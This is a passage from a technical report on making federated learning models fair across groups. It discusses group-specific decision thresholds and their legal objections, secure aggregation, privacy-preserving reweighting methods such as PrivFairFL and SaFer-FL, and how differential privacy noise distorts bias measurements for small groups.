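where $a$ is +1 for men and −1 for women, $p_a$ is the group's share of the federation, and $p_{a,k}$ is the share of the federation that belongs to the group and applies to participant $k$. The number $\lambda$ adjusts for the global gap and is the same everywhere. Each participant has its own $\mu_k$ to adjust for its local gap.

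Suppose the two lenders, one with 90% women and the other with 90% men, need a $\lambda$ of 0.05. Men need a score of 0.55 at either lender and women need 0.45. If this favours women too much at Northside, Northside can add a local adjustment of −0.01, which lowers its threshold for men from 0.55 to 0.45 and raises its threshold for women only from 0.45 to 0.46. The men's threshold moves much further because Northside has few men, so changing it affects fewer decisions.

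FedFACT extends this approach to decisions with more than two possible answers. It adjusts the model's probability for each answer according to the person's group and participant, then chooses the answer with the highest adjusted value. Each participant calculates its own local adjustment and exchanges only the global adjustment with the server, whereas Duan and colleagues' method requires each participant to report its results for every group.

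Zhang and colleagues compared both versions of FedFACT with Duan and colleagues' method. The table gives demographic parity results for two of their four datasets. The local gap in the table is the widest gap at any participant, not the average.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Global gap | Widest local gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FedAvg | 84.5% | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| | Duan and colleagues | 81.1% | 0.026 | 0.059 |
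| | FedFACT, during training | 82.0% | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| | FedFACT, after training | 82.7% | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| COMPAS | FedAvg | 69.7% | 0.277 | 0.359 |
| | Duan and colleagues | 64.5% | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| | FedFACT, during training | 61.2% | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| | FedFACT, after training | 67.3% | 0.014 | 0.064 |

FedFACT's correction after training was more accurate than Duan and colleagues' method, with narrower gaps, on both datasets and on two others, one of celebrity photographs and one of Brazilian school exam records. The higher accuracy is to be expected, because adjusting borderline decisions should reduce accuracy less than ignoring some people's records. When Zhang and colleagues divided the data so that the link between group and outcome varied between participants, FedFACT's lead in accuracy shrank on Adult (81.3% compared with 81.0%) and COMPAS, stayed about the same on the photographs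 and grew on the exam records.

### The objection to group thresholds

All these corrections after training use a person's sex or race to make the decision. A lender can approve one applicant and reject another with the same score only because one is a woman and the other a man. Critics see this as the unequal treatment that discrimination law exists to prevent.

Some laws explicitly prohibit using different thresholds for different groups. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores in employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so a federation of US employers could hardly adopt such thresholds for hiring. The rules differ between countries and between sectors such as lending and medicine. A method's success on benchmark data therefore does not show whether a particular federation may use it.

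Defenders reply that the same score can mean different things for different groups. Doctors, for example, diagnose anaemia at a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men. A model trained on few records from one group may also score that group's members too low, and a single threshold would then penalise them for the lack of data. Such adjustments can be controversial even in medicine. In 2021 a task force of US kidney specialists recommended removing race from the standard formula for estimating kidney function.

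This reply is a weak defence of LoGoFair and FedFACT. In their theory, the score is already the person's true probability of the outcome, given their group and participant, so it means the same for everyone. The thresholds still differ because they are meant to close a gap rather than correct misleading scores. A federation that only wanted to correct the scores could recalibrate them for each group and then apply a single threshold.

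Another defence is that the recorded outcomes reflect discrimination. If loan officers used to refuse creditworthy women, a model that predicts their decisions will score women too low, and a lower threshold for women compensates. This argument is more persuasive when the model predicts past approvals than when it predicts repayment. But the methods base the adjustment on the size of the gap, not on an estimate of how biased the records are, so they could correct too much or too little.

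Random decisions and levelling down are harder to defend. Under Duan and colleagues' method, two people of the same sex with identical records at the same lender can get different decisions by chance. When the lender refuses a creditworthy man at random, no woman gets a loan as a result. FedFACT's thresholds avoid this randomness but can still close a gap by making approval harder for the favoured group. A federation could prevent that by requiring that no group's approval rate fall, but lenders would then make more wrong approvals.

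The version of FedFACT that works during training requires data on people's sex or race, but the finished model does not use it to make decisions. On Adult, this version was 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the correction after training, and on COMPAS 6.2 points less. Some of this difference may come from the algorithms rather than the missing attribute. Without sex as an input, a model can favour women only indirectly, through characteristics such as occupation, so it may help men in mostly female jobs and miss women in mostly male ones. Critics may see this as the same unequal treatment, made less visible.

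A federation could also look for a fairer model among those that are about equally accurate. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) examines 50 such models for each of several accuracy tolerances, on US income data and Dutch census data. The models' demographic disparities varied, more at some participants than at others. Choosing the fairest model would require no group-specific thresholds and would reduce accuracy only slightly. But the fairest model for one participant may not be the fairest for another, so the participants would still have to agree on whose disparity matters most.

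## What encrypted aggregation hides and what can still be computed

Many corrections for bias depend on information about individual participants, such as their updates or their local gaps. Federations often encrypt this information so that the server receives only totals. The server cannot identify which participant is making the shared model biased, but it can still measure the global gap, and several corrections need only totals.

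### Why federations encrypt updates

Participants keep their records, but the updates they send can reveal those records. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single update computed in one training step, without interfering in the training. In FedAvg, participants take many local steps before sending an update, which makes reconstruction harder but does not rule it out.

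An attacker can do harm without recovering a whole record. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model for a particular disease. Anyone who can tell that a patient's record was in the training data learns something about that patient's health.

Fairness scores also leak information. *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, 2025) uses them in an attack that infers whose records were in the training data. On unbalanced data, the attack was about 20% more accurate than earlier ones. A federation that encrypts its updates but collects each participant's local fairness gap without encryption is therefore only partly protected.

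The usual threat is an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this as the assumption behind most deployed systems.

### How the masks cancel

Secure aggregation stops such a server from reading any single update. Researchers at Google published the first practical protocol in 2017, and *DisAgg* (2026) summarises how it works:

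1. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret key that the server does not know. From the key, both generate the same list of random numbers, one for each parameter. This list is their mask.
2. Before sending its update, one member of the pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.
3. The server adds up all the messages. Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and only the sum of the updates remains.

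Suppose lenders A, B and C want to add 3, 8 and 5. They use arithmetic that wraps round at 100, as a clock wraps round at 12. A and B share the mask 41, A and C share 77, and B and C share 20.

| Lender | Real value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 41 + 77 | 121, which wraps to 21 |
| B | 8 | − 41 + 20 | −13, which wraps to 87 |
| C | 5 | − 77 − 20 | −92, which wraps to 8 |
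| Sum | 16 | 0 | 116, which wraps to 16 |

The server can compute that the total is 16. A's message of 21 reveals nothing more, because the masks are random and every actual value from 0 to 99 was equally likely to produce that message. For FedAvg, each participant first rounds its parameters to whole numbers and multiplies them by its number of records. The server then divides the sum by the total number of records.

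If C goes offline before sending its message, its masks no longer cancel. The server gets 21 + 87 = 108, which wraps to 8, although A and B's real total is 11. To prepare for this, each participant gives the others pieces of its keys in advance, so that together they can help the server remove C's masks. But if C is only late, and its message arrives after the server has learned its masks, the server can read C's update. Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that the others reveal the shared masks of a participant that has dropped out, or the private mask of one that has not, but never both for the same participant. The full protocol takes five rounds of messages.

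Institutions rarely drop out, so they can use simpler protocols. In *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning*, Taiello, Cansiz and colleagues (2024) tested two protocols on four medical datasets, including heart disease records from four hospitals and brain scans from three. Masking took less than 1% of the total time when participants trained on ordinary processors. On a graphics processor, which trains much faster, encryption took about 40% of the total time for a model with 7.4 million parameters. The added computing time is not a serious obstacle for a hospital network. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but they did not measure whether any loss fell equally on different groups.

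### What the server can no longer see

Suppose the three lenders change the parameter that responds to sex by +0.9, −0.1 and −0.2. The server receives the sum, 0.6. It would receive the same sum if each lender had raised the parameter by 0.2, so the sum does not show whether one lender is strongly biased or all three are slightly biased.

The server therefore cannot calculate Chang and Shokri's influence measure, or the median of the updates, which Yu and colleagues tried in place of the average. Secure aggregation also rules out fairness methods in which the server tests each participant's update or model. In *FAIR-FATE* (2022), the server uses a small validation set to check whether each participant's update would make the shared model fairer, and gives more weight to those that would. A similar method in *Towards Multi-Objective Statistically Fair Federated Learning* (2022) scores each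 participant's model on a validation set to reduce the effect of biased or malicious participants.

Bias in the shared model is still measurable under encrypted aggregation. Any participant can test the model on its own records, and the server can test it on validation records if it has some. But if the model disfavours women, nobody can trace the problem to a particular lender.

One partial remedy is group testing, which laboratories use to find an infected blood sample without testing every sample separately. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes FedGT, which uses group testing to find malicious participants under secure aggregation. A federation of ten banks could adapt the idea to bias. The server would get totals for several overlapping subsets of banks and test the model that each total produces. If every subset containing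 a certain bank produced a more biased model, that bank would be the likely cause. However, a total from a smaller subset hides less about each bank's contribution.

### Which corrections work with totals alone

A federation can calculate the global gap exactly from totals. For equal opportunity, it needs the total numbers of creditworthy men and women, and how many of each the lenders approved. In the earlier example, both lenders truthfully report a gap of zero, but the totals would be 99 approvals among 100 creditworthy men and 1 among 100 creditworthy women, so the server would find a global gap of 98 percentage points.

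The server can also compute the average local gap if participants submit their gaps, or count how many gaps exceed 0.10 if each participant submits a 1 when its gap is above that threshold and a 0 otherwise. Secure aggregation cannot reveal the widest local gap directly because it only reveals sums.

The table applies the same test to the main corrections.

| Method | What the server needs | Are sums enough? |
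|---|---|---|
| Local reweighting | Only the average of the models | Yes |
| Global reweighting | Total counts by group and outcome | Yes |
| FairFed | The global gap, the average distance from it and the weighted sum of the models | Yes |
| FedFB and worst-group training | The model's results for each group across the federation | They should be, although the published methods collect results from each participant |
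| Calibrated updates | The shared models | Yes |
| Fairis | The length of each update, so that the server can shrink long ones | No |
| Duan and colleagues' correction | Each participant's results for every group | No |
| FAIR-FATE | Each participant's model | No |

FairFed gives each participant a different weight, and Ezzeldin and colleagues make this work with secure aggregation by having participants calculate their own weights. In each round, a first secure sum produces the global gap, which the server sends to everyone. Each participant works out its distance from that gap, and a second sum gives the average distance. Each participant then updates its weight and multiplies its model by it, and a third sum combines the weighted models.

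Encrypted aggregation hides each participant's gap and weight from the server, so the server cannot check the weights. A participant could multiply its model by ten times its proper weight, and the server would see only an unusually large sum.

Fairis could calculate its weights in the same way, because each weight depends only on the participant's own gap and a total. Trivedi and colleagues instead have participants send their gaps to the server openly. Their limit on the length of each update would be harder to enforce under encrypted aggregation, because the server could not see individual updates. It would have to rely on participants to shrink their own updates, which a malicious participant would not do.

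Bendoukha and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The server can therefore weight each participant's update by its fairness score without seeing the score, with about 5% extra computing overhead. The encryption does not verify that the scores are true.

Global reweighting needs very little information and can be effective. On the very uneven Adult data, Ezzeldin and colleagues found that it narrowed the equal opportunity gap between the sexes from 0.174 to 0.030, compared with 0.052 for the best local method. On COMPAS, by race, it barely helped (0.060 compared with 0.065). They used exact counts, without noise. The next two systems let a federation obtain such counts without exposing any participant's own.

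### PrivFairFL: weights from hidden counts

*PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) uses secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several servers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. A participant with 100 approved women could split this count into 637 and 463, which add up to 100 if sums wrap round to 0 at 1,000, and send one number to each of two servers. Either number alone looks random. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all participants, and the servers can find the real total only by combining their two sums. MPC can also multiply, divide and compare hidden numbers, but the servers must exchange many more messages to do so.

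The main version of the method, PrivFairFL-Pre, corrects the training data in four steps:

1. Each participant counts its records for every combination of group and outcome, splits the counts and sends the pieces to the servers.
2. The servers add up the counts without seeing them, and add some noise to each total for privacy.
3. They calculate a weight for each combination.
4. They publish the weights, and the participants apply them in training.

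The weight for group $s$ and outcome $y$ is

$$W(s,y) = \frac{N}{4\,C(s,y)},$$

where $C(s,y)$ is the number of records with that combination in the whole federation and $N$ is the total. The 4 is the number of combinations. Suppose that a federation of lenders has 1,400 records, and ignore the noise.

| Group and outcome | Records | Weight | Records × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, approved | 600 | 0.58 | 350 |
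| Men, refused | 400 | 0.88 | 350 |
| Women, approved | 100 | 3.50 | 350 |
| Women, refused | 300 | 1.17 | 350 |

The lenders approved 60% of men and 25% of women. After weighting, the approval rate is 50% for both. Women also have the same total weight as men, although they make up only 400 of the 1,400 records. The reweighting that Abay and colleagues used would give weights of 0.83 to approved men, 1.25 to rejected men, 2.00 to approved women and 0.67 to rejected women. These weights also equalise the approval rates, but men keep their larger share of the total weight.

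Giving every combination the same total weight makes a quarter of the training depend on 100 approved women, so any peculiarity in their records has a large effect. The weights also make both outcomes equally common. If a disease affects 2% of patients, the model trains as if it affected half of them, and its probabilities will be much too high unless someone corrects them afterwards.

Pentyala and colleagues designed the method for phones, whose owners each belong to one group. When the participants are institutions, each submits a count for every combination. The researchers tested the method on 109 people's ratings of advertisements and 75 people's film ratings from MovieLens, with sex as the protected attribute.

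| Method | Advertisements: accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Films: accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated training | 85.0% | 0.089 | 59.0% | 0.081 |
| Privacy noise, no correction | 85.2% | 0.070 | 58.3% | 0.026 |
| Correction with noise added by each participant | 83.5% | 0.036 | 58.5% | 0.042 |
| PrivFairFL-Pre | 83.6% | 0.018 | 58.5% | 0.042 |

On the advertisements, PrivFairFL-Pre reduced the gap by four-fifths and did better than a version without MPC in which participants added noise to their own data. On the films, MPC made no difference, and noise without any correction produced a narrower gap than either version. The film results are weak evidence because about 58% of the ratings were positive, so a model that predicted everyone would like every film would be about 58% accurate and have no gap.

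A second version, PrivFairFL-Post, does not change training but finds a separate decision threshold for each group. Participants send the servers hidden copies of their predictions, true outcomes and protected attributes, and the servers compare every prediction with 1,001 possible thresholds. This narrowed the equal opportunity gap to 0.008 on the advertisements and 0.006 on the films, with little effect on accuracy. On the advertisements, the calculation took from about two hours to two weeks, depending on how many servers took part and what kind of dishonesty they had to withstand. PrivFairFL-Pre took less than four seconds in every case.

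Much of that time seems avoidable, because the calculation reduces to sums. At each threshold, the servers need only eight totals: the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for men and for women. Each participant could count these in its own records and submit 8,008 numbers, covering all the thresholds, to an ordinary secure sum. MPC is worth the extra time for calculations that do not reduce to sums.

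### SaFer-FL: the same idea without extra servers

PrivFairFL needs at least two servers that will not share what they receive. *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (El Bacha, Akram and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In its system, SaFer-FL, participants send their counts through the same secure aggregation that protects their updates. The server receives the four totals, calculates the weights and sends them back.

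El Bacha and colleagues also claim to have improved the weights. They argue that the total $N$ in PrivFairFL's formula reflects mainly the larger group, and replace it with

$$N_{\text{new}} = \alpha N_w + \beta N_m,$$

where $N_w$ and $N_m$ are the numbers of women's and men's records, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of participants that are men and women. In the lending example, if half of the participants were men and half women, $N_{\text{new}}$ would be 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 700. The weights would be 0.29, 0.44, 1.75 and 0.58, which are exactly half the old ones. An approved woman's record still counts six times as much as an approved man's.

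The new term always multiplies all four weights by the same number, and in SaFer-FL this has no effect at all. Each participant minimises the loss

$$L = \frac{\sum_i W(s_i,y_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i W(s_i,y_i)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on record $i$. If every weight halves, the top and bottom of the fraction both halve and $L$ stays the same. The new term therefore cannot explain any improvement. This is fortunate for institutions, because a bank with customers of both sexes is neither a man nor a woman, and it can leave the term out.

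Dividing by the sum of the weights changes the method and may make it worse. In the MovieLens test, each participant is one person, so all of a participant's records are for the same sex. The formula gives a woman's records more weight on average than a man's, but dividing by their total weight removes this difference. The method then corrects only the balance between positive and negative ratings within each sex. An institution that serves mostly women would lose some of its intended influence in the same way. The server could restore this influence by weighting each participant by the total weight of its records, which secure aggregation also allows.

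The table gives SaFer-FL's results, again with sex as the protected attribute. The equalised odds figure here is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, not the larger of the two.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Equalised odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Plain federated training | 70.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| | SaFer-FL, no noise | 70.4% | 0.018 | 0.025 |
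| | SaFer-FL, ε = 1 | 68.0% | 0.043 | 0.070 |
| MovieLens | Plain federated training | 62.4% | 0.141 | 0.091 |
| | PrivFairFL-Pre | 58.5% | 0.051 | 0.042 |
| | SaFer-FL, no noise | 62.0% | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
| | SaFer-FL, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 0.042 | 0.001 |

The fair comparison on MovieLens is between PrivFairFL and SaFer-FL with privacy noise at ε = 1, because the PrivFairFL figures match those that Pentyala and colleagues published for a run at that setting. Most of the large advantage that SaFer-FL appears to have without noise then disappears. Its equalised odds figure is 0.042, compared with 0.051 for PrivFairFL, and its accuracy is only 0.3 percentage points higher. Its equal opportunity gap is still much narrower, at 0.001, but the gap was 0.036 with less noise (ε = 5) and 0.020 with less still (ε = 10). These erratic changes suggest that chance plays a large part, which is likely with only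 about 24 women in the data.

The baseline is also doubtful. El Bacha and colleagues report gaps of 0.141 and 0.091 for plain federated training on MovieLens, which are identical to the gaps Pentyala and colleagues reported for a pooled model. The federated model in Pentyala and colleagues' experiments had narrower gaps, 0.096 and 0.081.

The COMPAS results are better evidence that the method works. The equal opportunity gap fell by about four-fifths, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A positive prediction means that the defendant will reoffend, so equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly flags male and female reoffenders. Wrongful flags matter more to defendants. The gap between men and women in the rate of wrongful flags, which follows from the other two figures, fell from about 0.03 to 0.01.

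The improvement most likely comes from balancing groups and outcomes, which PrivFairFL already did. El Bacha and colleagues did not compare the old and new weights under the same loss and noise, but according to their own formula, the results would have been identical. SaFer-FL's real contribution is obtaining the counts without extra servers.

### Whom the participants must trust

SaFer-FL starts with a trusted dealer, who creates the secret keys for every participant and for the server, although El Bacha and colleagues say it needs no infrastructure beyond what federated learning already uses. A dealer who kept copies of the keys could read any participant's counts and updates. The dealer is not essential, since participants in one protocol that Taiello and colleagues tested create their own keys and work out the server's key jointly.

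PrivFairFL depends on its computing servers instead. In the fastest arrangement, with three servers, any two that combine their pieces can read everything. A two-server arrangement stays secure even if one server breaks the rules, but it takes 3.6 seconds instead of 0.02. This delay hardly matters for weights that a federation calculates once before training. It is harder to find organisations that every participant trusts not to collude, although in a federation of hospitals, some hospitals could run the servers.

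How well encryption protects participants' updates also depends on the software. Taiello and colleagues point out that in NVFlare, a widely used framework, all participants share one secret key. If one participant passes the key to the server, the server can decrypt everyone's updates.

SaFer-FL also assumes that participants are honest, and neither system can check whether a count is true. Suppose that one lender in the example reports 900 approved women who do not exist. The total for approved women rises from 100 to 1,000, so their weight falls from 3.5 to 0.58, while the weight for refused women rises to 1.92. In the weighted data, the approval rate is still 50% for men but 9% for women, compared with 25% for women in the original records. The false count makes the correction increase the bias, and encryption hides which lender sent it.

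Researchers are trying to check the quality of updates while keeping them hidden. *PRoVeFL* (2026) calls it a significant challenge to keep updates private, resist malicious participants and verify the server's work all at once, and notes that existing methods for combining these goals are often slow or require more trust. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) aims to certify both which outliers the server excluded and how it combined the remaining updates, although an outlier may also come from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

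Even if everyone is honest, the totals can reveal a single member's figures. In a federation of two hospitals, each can subtract its own figures from the total to find the other's. In a larger federation of banks, the server could compare the totals before and after a new bank joins. If the number of approved women rises from 100 to 104, the new bank approved four women.

The sum of the updates can also reveal participants' training data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious participant could recover up to 80% of other participants' sentences, word for word, from the combined update of a language model. Secure aggregation cannot prevent this, because it delivers the exact sum. To protect individuals from what the sum reveals, a federation has to add noise to it, which makes it slightly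 inaccurate.

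## How privacy noise affects small groups and the measurement of bias

The noise that protects individuals usually reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. It can also distort measurements of bias, making a biased model look fair or a fair one look biased. A federation can still train a model that is both private and fair, but how much accuracy it loses depends on how many people each noisy figure covers, and on whether the federation adds noise once or every participant adds its own.

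### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in only one person's record. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for every set of possible results $R$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta.$$

A smaller epsilon ($\varepsilon$) means that one record can change the result less, so privacy is stronger. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for results that break the limit. If $\delta$ is zero and a result has a 10% chance of occurring without a certain patient's record, its chance with her record is at most 11.1% when epsilon is 0.1, and at most 27.2% when it is 1. At an epsilon of 10 the limit is meaningless, because it is the 10% chance multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

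*Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) requires everything a participant in the federation sends to satisfy differential privacy, with an epsilon that each participant can set for itself. This protects people even from a server that reads every message.

The differential privacy guarantee limits how much a model can learn about a very small group. If two datasets differ in five records, the probability of producing any given model can differ between them by a factor of at most $e^{5\varepsilon}$, which is 1.65 at an epsilon of 0.1. A federation with only five patients from some group must therefore produce much the same model with or without them, whatever algorithm it uses. For 500 patients the factor is $e^{50}$, which is too large to constrain the model in practice.

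### Clipping and noise in training

The standard method of private training, DP-SGD, changes how a participant computes each step. For each record $i$ in a batch of $B$, it computes the gradient $g_i$, the change in the parameters that the record calls for. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the sum:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

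Clipping prevents any record from moving the sum by more than $C$, so the noise only needs to hide a change of that size. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the strength of the protection. The total epsilon also depends on the number of steps, because every step reveals a little more about the data.

Clipping and noise both affect small groups more. A model usually fits a small group less well, so that group's records have larger errors and longer gradients, which clipping shortens. Suppose a batch has 95 majority records and 5 minority records, gradients within each group point the same way, and $C$ and $\sigma$ are both 1.

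| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 95 | 5 |
| Length of each gradient | 0.8 | 4 |
| Combined length before clipping | 76 | 20 |
| Combined length after clipping | 76 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise in the group's direction | 1 | 1 |

Clipping cuts the minority's share of the total from 21% to 6%. The noise is then 1/5 as large as the minority's signal and 1/76 as large as the majority's. A batch ten times the size would multiply both signals by ten and leave the noise unchanged, so more data helps the minority most.

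*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) first reported that differentially private training reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups than for others. Most later work on privacy noise and fairness, including work on federated training, starts from this finding.

Common settings are likely to clip some unusual records. When testing private training in *FinP*, Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki (2025) set the clipping limit $C$ close to the 90th percentile of the gradient lengths in a trial run, so about one gradient in ten exceeded it. They argue that uniform noise then makes the model less accurate for everyone and fails to hide the distinctive updates of participants with unusual data.

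### Noise compared with encryption

Wasif, Chen and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of privacy methods in *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (AIES 2025). They simulated 50 participants using four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), brain scans of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, and credit-card transactions. They combined noise, homomorphic encryption and MPC with methods such as q-FFL, which gives more weight to participants with high losses. They measured fairness as the variance in loss between participants, so the study is about participant parity and has no direct evidence on sex or race.

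Wasif and colleagues conclude that encryption is fairer than noise when participants' data differ, and that noise can increase the disparity in loss by up to 20%, but their results are less clear than these conclusions suggest. The table gives the variance in loss on the unevenly divided digits. A higher $q$ means a stronger correction.

| Protection | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added by the server | 0.063 | 0.164 | 0.093 |
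| Homomorphic encryption | 0.079 | 0.091 | 0.003 |
| MPC | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

Without a correction, participants' losses were slightly more equal with noise than with encryption. With the strongest correction, they were far more equal with encryption, which suggests that noise prevented the correction from working. This is plausible because q-FFL relies on differences between participants' losses and updates, which noise obscures.

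When participants added the noise themselves, the results on the same digits contradicted the study's conclusion. Raising epsilon from 2 to 8, which reduces the noise, increased the variance in loss under q-FFL from 0.015 to 0.073, though Wasif and colleagues describe this as a fall. On evenly divided Fashion-MNIST, less noise did reduce the variance, from 0.0064 to 0.0022. One possible explanation for the digit results is that a very noisy model performs about equally badly for all participants, which counts as fair by this measure.

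Wasif and colleagues also treat noise and encryption as substitutes when they advise preferring encryption in medicine and finance. Encryption hides the updates on their way to the server, but the finished model can still reveal who was in the training data. On the uneven digits, their score for this risk was 0.48–0.55 with noise added by the server and 0.70–0.77 with encryption. (The score cannot exceed 0.5 under their formula, so only the ordering is informative.) A hospital that chose encryption alone to protect fairness would give up some of its patients' privacy.

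### Noise in a measured gap

To publish a count with differential privacy, a participant can add Laplace noise, a random number whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people, however large the count. Dividing it by the size of the group gives the effect on the group's approval rate. For comparison, the last column gives the ordinary chance error in a rate of 50%.

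| People in the group | Typical error from noise | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

In a group of 4,000 people, the noise matters less than the chance error in any audit, but in a group of 40 it makes the rate useless. The noise and the chance error are equal when the group has $8/\varepsilon^2$ members, which is 800 people at an epsilon of 0.1 and 8 at an epsilon of 1. A federation may therefore be able to measure its global gap with a level of noise that would make a small hospital's measurement of its local gap useless.

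This advantage depends on adding the noise once, to the total. Suppose 100 lenders each have 40 female applicants. If each lender adds its own noise at an epsilon of 0.1, the errors partly cancel, but the total is still off by about 141 people, which shifts the approval rate among all 4,000 women by 0.035. Noise added once to the total would shift the rate by 0.004. PrivFairFL gets this benefit by adding noise inside the encrypted calculation. With ordinary secure aggregation, each participant could add a small share of the noise, but participants who colluded could subtract their own shares and weaken the protection.

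A gap is the difference between two noisy rates, so its error is larger than that of either rate. With 40 men and 40 women, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. Because a gap is reported without its sign, noise also tends to widen it. With the same numbers of applicants, a lender that approved men and women at the same rate would report an average gap of about 0.38. Under a rule such as Fairis, which gives less weight to participants with wide gaps, a fair lender could lose influence because it had few applicants and protected their privacy.

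Duan and colleagues tested the effect of adding noise to the figures used in their post-training correction. One participant again held the records of people with a PhD in the Adult census data, and the other held everyone else's. Each participant added Laplace noise with a scale of $1/(n_k\varepsilon)$ to the shares it sent to the server, so the participant with fewer records $n_k$ added more noise. The gaps are for demographic parity between the sexes.

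| Epsilon | Accuracy | Global gap | Local gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no correction | 84.8% | 0.215 | 0.287 |
| Correction without noise | 81.3% | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 81.7% | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 82.0% | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 81.5% | 0.072 | 0.076 |

At an epsilon of 0.05, the local and global gaps were four to five times as wide as without noise, but the correction still removed about three-quarters of FedAvg's local gap and two-thirds of its global gap. At an epsilon of 1, the noise made almost no difference. Accuracy did not fall as the noise increased, probably because a less exact correction leaves more of the original model's decisions unchanged.

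The global gap grew as much as the local one, so combining participants brought no visible benefit here. There were only two participants, each adding its own noise, so little of the noise could cancel out.

The privacy in this experiment is weaker than the epsilons indicate. The noise protects only the figures used for the correction, not the FedAvg model. A person whom the model classifies correctly also counts towards two of the shares that the participant sends, so the total epsilon for those figures is about twice the stated one. The experiment shows that a correction can still work with noisy statistics, but it does not test what happens when the training is private too.

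### Hiding which group a person belongs to

Instead of adding noise to updates or counts, a participant can randomise the protected attribute itself. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FedPF*, do this in a federation that trains as a game between two players. The learner, on the participants' side, minimises errors, and the auditor, on the server's side, raises a penalty when the gap between groups exceeds a limit. Before training on a batch, the participant replaces some people's recorded groups with false ones. With two groups, it keeps the true group with probability

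$$\pi = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 73% at an epsilon of 1 and 52.5% at an epsilon of 0.1.

Randomly changing some group labels mixes the two groups together, so the auditor measures a narrower gap than the real one. Sun and colleagues' formula gives the measured gap for two groups as $(2\pi - 1)$ times the true gap, where $\pi$ is the probability that a label is left correct. A true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.092 at an epsilon of 1 and as 0.010 at an epsilon of 0.1. If the limit is 0.05, the auditor would penalise the model in the first case and pass it in the second. With these figures, the auditor would miss the violation at any epsilon below about 0.51.

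Sun and colleagues give their own condition for when privacy hides discrimination, but it covers too few cases. For a true gap of 0.20 and a limit of 0.05, the condition holds only if epsilon is negative, which is impossible, so the federation would never get a warning. Their formula for the visible gap also assumes that both groups are the same size, but randomising the attribute hides discrimination most when it is against a small group. If only 10% of the people are women and epsilon is 1, most of the people whom the noisy records label as women are men. A true gap of 0.20 then appears as 0.039, instead of the 0.092 expected for equal groups, and the model passes.

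The participants know how often they replaced the true group, so they can scale the visible gap back up. But this also multiplies the chance error by about 20 at an epsilon of 0.1. With 4,000 men and 4,000 women, the corrected gap would typically be off by about 0.22. Adding Laplace noise once to the number of approvals in each group, at the same epsilon, would cause an error of 0.005. A lender already knows its customers' sex and could add noise to the totals it shares, so it gains little by falsifying its training records.

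The experiments are weak evidence that the method overcomes this problem. Sun and colleagues ran a federation of six small computers for five rounds and claim that FedPF discriminated less than every other method they tested, even under strict privacy. But in their results for the Adult data, with age as the protected attribute, FedPF ranks second at the two strictest settings. At an epsilon of 0.01 its gap was 0.711, compared with 0.656 for the best method and 0.853 for FedAvg, all with standard deviations of about 0.19. With two groups, an epsilon of 0.01 makes the recorded group correct only 50.25% of the time, which is barely better than random guessing. A correction can hardly work with such labels, so the differences between the methods may be due to chance. All three gaps are far too wide for any of the models to count as fair.

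### What a private and fair model costs

Xue and Yu provide the most exact account of how the two requirements add up. Their algorithm, FDP-Fair, aims to keep the demographic parity gap within a chosen limit, in two steps:

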